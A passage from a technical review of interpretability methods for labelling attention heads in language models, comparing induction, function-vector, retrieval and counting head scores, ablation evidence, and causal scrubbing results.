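The rates may be low in early layers because heads there have no clear operation, or because they write information for later components in a form that the unembedding matrix can't translate. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, names the second problem as the main limitation of projecting onto the vocabulary, because the method assumes that the middle of a model uses the same vector space as its output. An "Unclear" from GPT-4o therefore isn't evidence that an early head does nothing.

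The relation score also depends only on ranks. If we multiplied a head's output by 0.001, its score would stay the same even though the head would hardly affect any prediction.

### Newer methods

Several papers from 2026 fill some of these gaps, usually by reading one singular direction of a head at a time. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, include the QK circuit. They split it with the SVD into parts that each pair a direction $a_i$ at the query with a direction $b_i$ at the key, so that the attention score (before scaling) is

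$$x_{query}^T\, W_{QK}\, x_{key} = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(a_i \cdot x_{query})(b_i \cdot x_{key})$$

A part raises the score when both vectors point along its directions or both point the opposite way, so each direction may need two labels.

The researchers had a language model describe each of the top three directions of every head in Llama 3.2 1B, based on texts in which the direction was active. They then tested how well each description predicted which other texts would activate the direction. In head 11.25, one query direction responds to words about festivals, and the matching key direction responds to months, holidays and seasonal events. This lets a later "pumpkin" attend to "Halloween" and pick up its meaning. Setting the pair's singular value to zero disrupted the attention. Other directions in the same head have a different role related to locating positions, which a single label such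 as "Halloween head" would miss.

This method loses the main advantage of MAPS because its labelling needs text. Many directions also got a prediction score of zero. Cho and colleagues warn that even high scores don't show that a direction is meaningful, because earlier work produced plausible descriptions for random features. Their formula leaves out rotary position encoding, so it doesn't account for how distance affects the match.

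In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) interpret heads without using data and describe them with phrases instead of single tokens. They study the image-processing half of CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. For each singular direction of a head's OV circuit, their method picks the phrase that fits best, subtracts what it explains, and looks for another phrase that fits the remainder and resembles those already chosen. The method can therefore describe a direction for "a red apple" as a combination of "red" and "apple" instead of only the nearer of the two. It described one direction in head 22.7 as "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". However, the method relies on CLIP's shared space and leaves out attention, and the researchers applied it only to the last four layers.

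*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds the tokens that best represent a head's whole subspace by projecting the unembedding matrix onto it. This method doesn't require individual SVD directions to be meaningful, but unlike MAPS, it doesn't pair inputs with outputs.

All of these methods analyze one head at a time. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead trained a method to divide the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into pieces. The pieces had to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. The model also had to keep working when an adversary chose which of the unneeded pieces to remove. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads, including the pieces used to attend to the previous token.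 If larger models are similar, even perfect descriptions of every head would split some operations across several descriptions.

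## Can every head be labelled from its activity on text?

MAPS works without running the model, so it can describe what a head would write but not when the head acts. Other surveys run the model on text and label each head by what it does there. Researchers have recorded the features in a head's output, the tokens the model predicts less well without the head, the information a classifier can extract from the head, and the positions the head attends to. The surveys differ on how many heads have a single job, partly because they define a job differently.

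### Features in the attention output

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the joined vector that holds the mixes from its 12 heads, before the output matrix. Each head supplies 64 of the vector's 768 numbers. Each feature that the autoencoder learns is a direction that is also 768 numbers long, so it splits into 12 slices, one per head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is the length of that head's slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

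$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

In a layer with three heads, a feature with slices of length 0.96, 0.28 and 0 is attributed 77 percent to the first head. A feature with slices of length 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 is split 40, 40 and 20 percent among the heads, so it would rank low on every head's list.

For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the highest shares and read the texts on which those features were most active. They recognised induction, previous-token and duplicate-token heads, as well as successor heads, which continue sequences such as "16, 17". They also found new types, including heads that copy prepositions. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The estimate that about 90 percent of the heads are polysemantic is based on the other 130, which had unrelated features.

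The paper's abstract raises this to "at least 90%", but the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Ten features are a small sample, so a head that looks single-purpose may have other roles. A person reading the features may also miss what they share. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic of the text and raise the logits of related words. The researchers counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but they could also have called it a general context head.

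Kissane and colleagues used ablation to check whether head 10.2 is polysemantic. Its features suggested that it both copies digits and completes web addresses. When they ablated each head in layer 10 in turn, ablating 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks.

The features also suggested a difference between two induction heads in layer 5. Head 5.5 responds when a single token repeats, while head 5.1 mostly responds to repeats of two or more tokens. On random tokens, the induction score of 5.1 rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the repeated stretch grew from one token to several, but 5.5 already scored 0.7 with one. The researchers then took real examples of longer repeats and replaced a token so that only one still matched. The score of 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still scored 0.43. A standard prefix-matching test would give both heads the same label.

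Kissane and colleagues used the same features to work out how GPT-2 small marks the position of the repeated name in the John and Mary task. The relevant features in layer 5 track whether the name came before or after "and". To test this, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other prompts, and measured how much of the logit difference remained, with 0 percent set at the result of zeroing those outputs. Outputs from prompts with new names and extra filler text, but the same order around "and", preserved 93 percent. Outputs from prompts that only changed "and" to "alongside" preserved 43 percent.

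However, the method gives an incomplete survey of heads. It ranks features by the length of their slices, regardless of how often each feature is active, so a rare behaviour can displace a common one from the top ten. It also favours features that belong mostly to one head over those that several heads share, which is one argument for studying features instead of heads. The features are also imperfect, as the researchers could interpret about 80 percent of those they sampled, but only 60 percent in layer 8.

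### The tokens a head affects most

Researchers can survey heads without using learned features by finding where the model's predictions get worse without each head. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, applied this method to all 16 heads of a two-layer model without MLP layers. They mean-ablated one head at a time on 100,000 samples of training text and kept the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. A program then tried four classes in a fixed order and stopped at the first match.

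| Order | Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Induction | the token continues a repeated sequence, and the head's largest weight is where an induction or previous-token head would put it | a name that recurs |
| 2 | Bracket matching | the token closes something that the text opened earlier | "neither … nor" |
| 3 | Skip n-gram | the tokens match a prepared list of patterns with gaps | "prevent … from" |
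| 4 | n-gram | the stretch from the most-attended token to the predicted one occurs at least twice among the affected tokens | "first-ever" |

The order in which the program tests the classes affects the result because bracket patterns are a special case of skip n-grams. The program labels a head that completes "neither … nor" as bracket matching only because it tests for that class first.

Each head takes the class that explains the largest share of its tokens, however small that share is. In the paper's hypothetical example, a head with 30 percent bracket patterns, 10 percent skip n-grams, 20 percent n-grams and 40 percent unexplained is labelled a bracket head. Among the real heads, bracket patterns explained 98 percent of the tokens for head 1.5, 43.2 percent for head 1.3 and 23.4 percent for head 0.7, and all three got that label. Skip n-grams explained another 32.6 percent for head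 1.3, including the full stops in abbreviations such as "N.A.S.A.", but the label doesn't show this.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues also read examples by hand. They found that many of the unexplained tokens for head 0.7 were brackets or similar tokens that the program had missed, for instance because its rule for closing quotation marks was too strict. They report that the classes cover almost all the affected tokens of every head, though for some heads they could establish this only after manual checks.

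Even a correct class only describes what the model gets wrong without the head, and a later head may be the one that does that task. Removing head 0.7 harms predictions of much the same tokens as removing head 1.5, but 1.5 attends mainly to the opening bracket, while 0.7 spreads its attention more widely. The researchers used path patching to disrupt only what 1.5 receives from a group of first-layer heads that includes 0.7. The model got worse at closing nested brackets, while the effect on simple ones was small by the end of training. Head 0.7 may therefore supply information that 1.5 uses to close the bracket, which would explain why removing either head has similar effects.

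A head's label can also change during training. After 8,500 training steps, removing head 0.7 mostly hurt the model's ability to complete words such as "transformation". By step 50,000, those words were no longer among the ones most affected by its removal.

The researchers estimated how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in each head's weights and tracked this measure through training. A clustering algorithm given only the resulting curves grouped the heads in the same way as their labels, with induction heads separate from those that memorise n-grams. This supports the broader types but doesn't validate the finer labels, and a survey of a larger model would need many more than four classes. The labels are also based on only the 1,000 worst-affected tokens for each head, so a head that helps slightly on most tokens could get its label from a few unusual ones.

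### Probes for cognitive functions

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with eight functions based on cognitive science: retrieval, knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making. They had GPT-4o break questions into steps and assign one function to each step. After human checks, 570 questions with 3,402 steps remained.

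As a model answered each step, the researchers recorded every head's output at the five most important tokens of the answer, which another model had picked. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that guesses the function of the step from these outputs. A head's importance for function $c$ is

$$I_j^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \hat{y}_c}{\partial x_j}\cdot x_j\right]$$

where $x_j$ is the head's output and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probe's score for the function. This estimates how much the *probe* relies on the head, but the language model may not use the same information. Suppose a head writes a particular signal whenever the answer contains a digit. The probe could use that signal to recognise calculation steps, even if no later component reads it and removing the head changes nothing.

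In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about images. On simple synthetic pictures, a linear probe can predict the number of objects with over 99 percent accuracy before the model has processed the input at all. The information is already in the picture, so finding it inside the model doesn't show that the model has counted anything.

Ma and colleagues therefore tested their labels by masking the selected heads (multiplying their outputs by 0.001) and comparing the effect with that of masking the same number of random heads. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed close to the original.

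| Model | Function | Random heads masked | Labelled heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Retrieval | 85 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Calculation | 83 | 66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Calculation | 70 | 80 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | Calculation | 44 | 44 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | Knowledge recall | 38 | 41 |

The model clearly depends on the retrieval heads in the first row. In the last three rows, masking the labelled heads did no more damage than masking random ones. This may be partly because the measure compares the wording of the answers, so a calculation with one wrong digit could still count as unchanged.

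Masking heads can also cause damage too broad to support a specific label. In Llama 3.1 8B, 38 percent of the knowledge-recall answers survived when the researchers masked the recall heads, but only 33 percent survived when they masked the retrieval heads. A second measure of similarity showed more damage from masking the recall heads. The labels worked better in Qwen3 8B, where 30 percent of the answers survived without the recall heads and 58 percent without the retrieval heads.

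Ma and colleagues also tried strengthening the heads by shifting each head's output in the direction that distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. On 49 questions whose answers appear in a given passage, Llama 3.1 8B got 28 right normally, none with its retrieval heads masked and 31 with them strengthened. Strengthening helped Qwen3 4B the most, raising its score from 25 to 34. On 100 school mathematics problems, strengthening the calculation heads of Llama 3.1 8B raised its score from 82 to 84, but so did strengthening the heads for semantic understanding. The evidence from masking that some of these heads matter is therefore stronger than the evidence from strengthening about what each group does.

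The number of heads with each label depends on the cutoff here too. In Llama 3.1 8B, 3.4 percent of heads, or about 35, were above a fixed importance score for inference, the smallest share for any function. When Ma and colleagues instead cut each ranked list where its curve flattens, they got 139 heads for inference and 59 for calculation. They acknowledge that assigning one function to each head is a simplification, and the same holds for assigning one function to each step.

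### Combining several measurements

Che and colleagues used three measurements to label heads for only one task, counting black dots, in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text. They made 100 pairs of images that differ in the number of dots, applied activation patching to each head, and measured how far the logits shifted between the two answers. (A table caption calls this ablation.) Of the model's 784 heads, 43 passed the threshold of 0.05.

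The researchers then measured how much of each head's attention goes to the image and projected the head's output onto the vocabulary. To make the projection work better in middle layers, they first applied a translation they had trained for each layer. Four of the heads show how the measurements differ.

| Head | Effect on the answer | Attention to the image | Correct number is the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
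| 26.26 | 0.80 | 3% | 55% |
| 18.10 | 0.52 | 94% | 3% |
| 22.13 | 0.29 | 54% | 48% |
| 19.23 | 0.15 | 54% | 14% |

Che and colleagues propose that *routing heads* carry information from the image to the text, and that *aggregation heads* later collect it into an answer. They count a head as routing if it puts more than half of its attention on the image. Aggregation heads attend to the image less and have the correct number as their top token more than 10 percent of the time. Heads 18.10 and 26.26 fit this division well. But head 22.13 combines high image attention with a readable number, and head 19.23, which the paper presents as a typical routing head, does too, though less clearly.

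Requiring a causal effect avoids labelling a head based on a readable signal that the model doesn't use. It also leaves the other 741 heads without a label from this test, and some of them may still help with counting. For example, patching would miss a head that detects dots in the same way regardless of how many there are.

"Counting head" may also be too narrow a name for the heads that passed. In a separate ablation test, the researchers listed the 20 most important heads for each of several visual tasks. They report that the list for counting overlaps by more than 33 percent with the lists for tasks that involve reasoning. They calculate overlap by dividing the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads in the two lists combined, so two lists that share 10 of their 20 heads overlap by 33 percent.

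### A census of attention in Mistral-7B

Oskin covered all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B by recording only where they attend. He used passages from four novels, with 102,400 query positions in total, and assigned each head's attention to one of twelve operations (his table lists thirteen) according to the position and type of the attended token. After excluding attention sinks, he found the following shares across the whole model.

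| Target | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words, such as articles, and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Structure, such as sentence starts, numbers and matching quotation marks | 5.8% |
| Induction targets | 3.4% |
| Earlier copies of the current token, or the token before them | 2.5% |

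The first row combines five operations, and the third matches none of the twelve. Oskin then measured each head's purity, the share of its non-sink attention that goes to its largest operation. He classed 1 head as near-pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. The median purity was only 23 percent.

But this result depends heavily on how finely the categories divide attention. Suppose a head gives 10 percent of its attention to the current token, 20 percent to the previous one, 25 percent to the seven before that, 35 percent to the rest of the nearest 64 and 10 percent to distant words. No single operation holds most of its attention, so the head looks diffuse. If we merge everything within 64 tokens into one "local" category, the same head is 90 percent local. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads became near-pure local heads, 159 mixed two families, and the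 other 674 mixed local attention with distant content and function words.

A purity score needs a baseline because merging categories can never lower it, and with a single category every head would score 100 percent. With the original categories, a head that divided its attention as the whole model does would score 18.4 percent. The median head scores 23 percent, so it is only a little more specialised. This comparison is better evidence of mixed behaviour than the word "diffuse", but it applies only to these categories.

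A head can also strongly prefer something rare but give it only a small share of its total attention. Induction targets get only 3.4 percent of the attention, partly because most queries have few or none. Oskin therefore also compared the attention on each induction target with the head's average attention at the same distance. In 107 heads, a target that follows a single matching token gets at least three times the average. In head 18.0, it gets about 21 times the average after one matching token and 176 times after two. Nearly all of the 107 heads respond more to longer matches, as head 5.1 does in GPT-2 small.

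To find out which operations carry information about the next word, Oskin took the 16 heads that contribute most to each of the largest operations and turned each group's attention into a simple copying rule. He added each rule to a basic word predictor and checked how often the result agreed with Mistral's own top choice. One rule used the distant-content heads' attention to choose an earlier occurrence of the current word, then copied what followed it. This raised agreement by about 1.6 percentage points, while the best way of choosing an occurrence from the text alone added just under 1 point. Attention to the current or previous token added at most 0.08 points, though those heads may gather information that later layers need.

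Oskin didn't ablate any heads, so the census can't show which of these operations the model depends on. It is also a single-author preprint that covers one model and only fiction. Llama 2 7B has a head that is active on GitHub code and mostly idle on Wikipedia, and a head like that could look quite different in a census of code.

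## Do different detection methods pick the same heads?

Different methods for finding the same type of head can produce different lists. Sometimes one list is wrong. In other cases, the methods measure different properties, and each list is correct for the property its method measures.

### Induction scores and function-vector scores

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called few-shot in-context learning. For instance, a model given "hot: cold, big: small, tall:" should continue with "short". Induction heads were long the main explanation for this ability, but a head that only copies earlier tokens can't produce "short", which isn't in the prompt. Other heads seem to write a vector that represents the task, here "give the opposite". Researchers call this a function vector (FV) because adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the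 task without useful examples.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared the two types in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured induction scores on repeated random tokens. Their FV score uses the same kind of test as the causal mediation analysis that Nam and colleagues compared with gating. For a task $t$, such as giving opposites, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers among a prompt's ten examples to get a prompt $\tilde{p}$ that no longer demonstrates the task. They then set one head's output to $\bar{a}^t$, its average over prompts with correct examples, and measured how much this raised the model's output for the correct answer $y$:

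$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

The score is an average over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each. A high score means the head's output helps restore performance on the task, wherever the head attends.

Yin and Steinhardt then took the top 2 percent of heads on each score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was on both lists, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. These percentages come from small numbers of heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2 percent is about 20 heads, so an overlap of 5 percent is a single head. Four of the 12 models have 144 heads or fewer, so each of their lists contains at most three heads.

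The scores are nevertheless correlated. In most of the models, the top FV heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads rank about as high for FV. In a model with 1,024 heads, a typical FV head would rank between about 50th and 100th for induction, far outside the top 20. Counting the top 10 percent of heads would therefore have produced much more overlap.

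To see which heads the models need, Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1 and 20 percent of heads and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used to compute the FV scores. Removing the top FV heads reduced accuracy the most, especially in larger models, but removing the top induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads. They then repeated the experiment, skipping any induction heads in the top 2 percent for FV and any FV heads in the top 2 percent for induction. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still reduced it greatly. In the smallest model, removing either type had similar effects.

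This comparison somewhat favours the FV heads, because the FV score selects heads by their effect on few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures only their attention on random tokens. Testing on separate tasks avoids selecting heads that matter only for the test tasks, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

The result also depends on how researchers measure in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's prediction error (loss) at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, since a model that uses context should predict later tokens better. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on this measure, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew.

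Olsson and colleagues noticed that, for most other heads, removing the head increased this measure of in-context learning. Suppose the loss is 4.0 at the 50th token and 3.5 at the 500th, a difference of 0.5. If removing a head raises the losses to 4.4 and 3.6, the difference grows to 0.8, although the model now predicts both tokens worse. Their explanation is that context can help the damaged model predict some tokens that it no longer predicts in the normal way.

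A head's type can also depend on when researchers measure it. The same head may count as an induction head early in training and as an FV head at the end. In the seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual FV heads started with induction scores as high as those of the specialised induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt plotted one head whose induction score fell as its FV score rose, and they found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

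They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that some heads later replace. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores may fall because their attention becomes more varied. They find this harder to reconcile with the ablations, in which removing FV heads without high induction scores still did a lot of harm.

### Why Crosbie and Shutova found a large effect

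Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads are essential for few-shot learning. They mean-ablated the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers. In their letter tasks, the model has to label a sequence "Foo" if it follows a pattern and "Bar" if it doesn't, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. In their word task, it has to distinguish one kind of word pair, such as a fruit and an animal, from another, such as a piece of furniture and a profession. The table shows accuracy in percent with ten examples in the prompt.

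| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |

Removing only about ten heads from Llama 3 8B thus cost it 31.6 points on the repetition task.

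Yin and Steinhardt think their results differ from earlier work mainly because they measured in-context learning differently. That may explain the difference from Olsson and colleagues, but Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

Overlap between the two kinds of heads is a more plausible explanation. Crosbie and Shutova selected heads by prefix matching alone, so some of the heads they removed may have mattered because they carry function vectors (FVs). But if a model's top 2 percent of heads by prefix matching and its top 2 percent by FV score have no heads in common, excluding FV heads makes no difference until a researcher removes more than 2 percent. Overlap can therefore explain the drop from removing 1 percent only if the two lists overlap in Llama 3 8B, and neither paper measured FV scores in that model.

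Other papers use different rules to select "induction heads". *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) ranks heads by a copy score and ablates the top 2 percent of each layer. This takes heads from every layer, whereas a single ranking of all heads can take most of them from the few layers with the highest scores.

The tasks probably matter as well. In the Foo/Bar tasks, the right answer is always a label already in the prompt, and a head can find the labels by attending to whatever followed earlier colons. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks ask for a new word, such as an opposite, a translation or a country's capital, so copying is less useful. Some of their other tasks do have the answer in the prompt.

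Crosbie and Shutova found large effects on ordinary classification tasks too, where the answer is again one of a few labels. When Llama 3 8B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1 percent of heads cut the benefit of having ten examples by 63.8 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for random heads.

They also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to induction targets. With the top 1 percent of heads blocked this way, Llama 3 8B scored 65.3 percent on the repetition task, not much better than the 59.7 percent it scored without those heads. So the heads' attention to these tokens clearly matters. But in the letter tasks the blocked targets were labels, line breaks and colons, and a head that builds a function vector might need to read the labels too. Measuring FV scores in Llama 3 8B and repeating the Foo/Bar experiment with the overlap excluded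 would help settle the question.

### Retrieval heads found by attention and by logits

The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues gives a head credit only when it attends most to the needle token that the model writes next. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) argue in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* that this misses heads that use the needle without copying the token they attend to. Suppose the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower" and the question is "Who has been to Paris?" A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki", but it would get no credit. On NoLiMa, a benchmark with questions of this kind, the top head's average retrieval score was 0.03, compared with 0.97 on the standard needle test.

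Their alternative, called LOCOS, measures what the head writes. When the model at position $i$ is about to produce the correct token $y$, the head's contribution to that token's logit from position $j$ is

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\,\left(u_y \cdot W_O v_j\right)$$

where $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for $y$. If the needle has $m$ tokens and the whole text has $N$, the score is

$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{m}{N-m}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

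averaged over the correct answer tokens. The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle, so a head that raises the logit of "Yuki" equally from every position scores zero. In the paper's illustration, one head puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Another puts only 0.08 there but adds 1.3. Attention ranks the first head higher, and LOCOS ranks the second higher.

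Gema and colleagues tested both kinds of ranking on six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing each head's query with its average query, so that the head's attention no longer depended on what the text was about. They measured how closely each model's answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with no heads disabled.

| Heads ranked by | 5 disabled | 50 disabled |
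|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Retrieval score on the standard needle test | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left scores between 0.358 and 0.402.

Unlike the retrieval score, LOCOS includes the OV circuit and compares the needle with the rest of the text. To separate the effects of these two changes, Gema and colleagues made the same comparison using attention weights alone. Disabling the 50 heads this version ranked highest left Qwen3-8B with a score of 0.148, so about half of the improvement over the standard retrieval score didn't need the OV circuit. Including the OV circuit improved the ranking in three models and made little difference in two. In Gemma-3-27B, attention alone did better when more heads were disabled. Disabling the top 20 heads ranked by attention alone left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

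Gema and colleagues compared the heads picked by LOCOS and by the retrieval score by ablating them and by looking at which layers they are in, but didn't count how many heads the two lists share. They found that the top-ten lists from LOCOS and activation patching share two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. LOCOS measures a head's direct effect, while patching measures its total effect. LOCOS picks several heads in the first layer of Gemma-3-12B that patching doesn't. This may be because later layers change what these heads write before it reaches the logits, or because testing one head at a time understates the importance of heads that work as a group.

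One objection to these ablations is that LOCOS selects heads that write the answer, so removing them is bound to hurt performance. To test this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as heads that support the answer from outside the needle. This did no more damage than disabling random heads. But a head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit when it attends to the needle, and removing such a head should not hurt performance, which makes the check less convincing. Disabling the top LOCOS heads left factual recall and simple arithmetic near their normal levels, which is better evidence that these heads specialise in retrieval.

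Disabling the top LOCOS heads also harmed literal retrieval in five of the six models, though less than it harmed performance on NoLiMa. On MuSiQue, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 0.55 to 0.08. But in both Gemma models and OLMo-3.1-32B, disabling the heads with the highest standard retrieval scores did more damage on MuSiQue than disabling the LOCOS heads, so LOCOS does not always find the heads that matter most for that test.

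### Name movers that score as induction heads

In GPT-2 small, two scores can pick out the same heads without distinguishing name movers from induction heads. Wang and colleagues measured prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 were all in the top tenth on both scores. By the usual two-part test, all four are good candidates for induction heads.

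In the task with John and Mary, path patching shows that heads 9.6 and 9.9 raise the logit of "Mary" directly, while 5.5 and 6.9 act through the S-inhibition heads. Repeated random tokens can't show this difference because they contain no names to choose between. Their only useful pattern is repetition, so heads with different roles elsewhere may all respond to it.

Measuring prefix matching on the task prompt itself could also distinguish the two pairs. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" ends with a word that occurred earlier, in "went to the store". A strict induction head at the final "to" should attend to "the", but the name movers attend mainly to "Mary". At the second "John", an induction head should attend to "went", as 5.5 and 6.9 do. This measurement still wouldn't show which later components use the output of 5.5 and 6.9.

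### Which disagreements are errors?

A disagreement between two scores involves an error if researchers use both to predict the same thing and one predicts it badly. For example, LOCOS and the retrieval score could both be used to find the heads that a model needs for NoLiMa. The retrieval score does this poorly in Qwen3-8B, where disabling its top five heads slightly improved the model's answers on that benchmark. LOCOS did better than the retrieval score on NoLiMa in all six models, but in Gemma-3-27B it was less reliable than its own attention-only version when Gema and colleagues disabled 20 or 50 heads. It would also be an error to blame the loss of induction for damage that came from removing function vectors, though it isn't clear how far Crosbie and Shutova's results involve this error.

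Other differences would remain even if every measurement were perfect, because the methods test different things. An induction score measures attention on repeated text, an FV score measures what a head's output can restore, and path patching identifies which later components use that output. Causal gating and causal mediation, which Nam and colleagues compare, also differ in this way, since a head can be necessary for a task without carrying the particular information that a mediation test moves between prompts. Head 9.9 can therefore have a high induction score and still be a name mover. Its score on random tokens doesn't establish that it is doing induction when it predicts "Mary".

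## How can a proposed label be tested on ordinary text?

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to find out what individual neurons in BERT represent. In this study, a neuron is one of the 768 numbers in the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a sentence. The researchers read the sentences that gave neuron 221 its highest values in each of three datasets. In questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked what songs mean. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described characters pulling out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a clear label for the neuron, but the label would have failed on the other two.

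Other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators read the top ten sentences for a sample of neurons, and both saw a pattern in 20 of 25 sets, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers, also produced patterns in 27 of 33 sets. A consistent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents what the examples share.

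Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences as vectors. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the vector space, so the furthest ten sentences in another dataset come from a different region.

### The same problem with heads

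The BERT study didn't test attention heads, but researchers also label heads by reading the texts where their attention or output is strongest. Any one collection of text may contain only some of the inputs that a head responds to, and prompts written for a single task cover an even narrower range.

Luger and colleagues found that a head's behaviour on the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. One example is the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory" to a position holding information about Zambia. To test this head, they wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as "all cities in" a country, although one is in a different country. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more strongly to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

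This makes the head look like an odd-one-out detector. On ordinary text, though, some of its examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. The 98 percent applies only to the sentences it was measured on, so it doesn't show how much of the head's behaviour elsewhere the label covers. To measure that, researchers can delete everything the label leaves out and see how much of the head's effect remains.

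### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about which information each component uses. The researcher runs the model on a text, but replaces every activation that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with the corresponding activation from another text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict about as well as before. If the hypothesis is that only one property of an activation matters, the replacement comes from a text that shares this property.

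One application tested induction heads 1.5 and 1.6 in a two-layer model without MLP layers. The researchers measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to predict better than knowing which tokens usually follow each other. The intact model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two heads processed an unrelated text. If scrubbing leaves a loss of $L$, the hypothesis recovers

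$$\frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

of the difference. A loss halfway between the two values counts as 50 percent. The score isn't a true fraction, because a scrubbed model can do worse than 0.213 or better than 0.160.

The first hypothesis was the standard account of induction, in which the head's key depends only on the previous-token head, and its query and value depend only on the tokens at their own positions.

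The researchers scrubbed each input separately and then all three together. The table shows the percentage of the loss recovered.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| 1. Add the first-layer heads, using their average attention | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
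| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed in queries and keys | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| 4. Return to 2, but simplify three of those heads in queries | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| 5. Add exceptions for the previous-token head in keys | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

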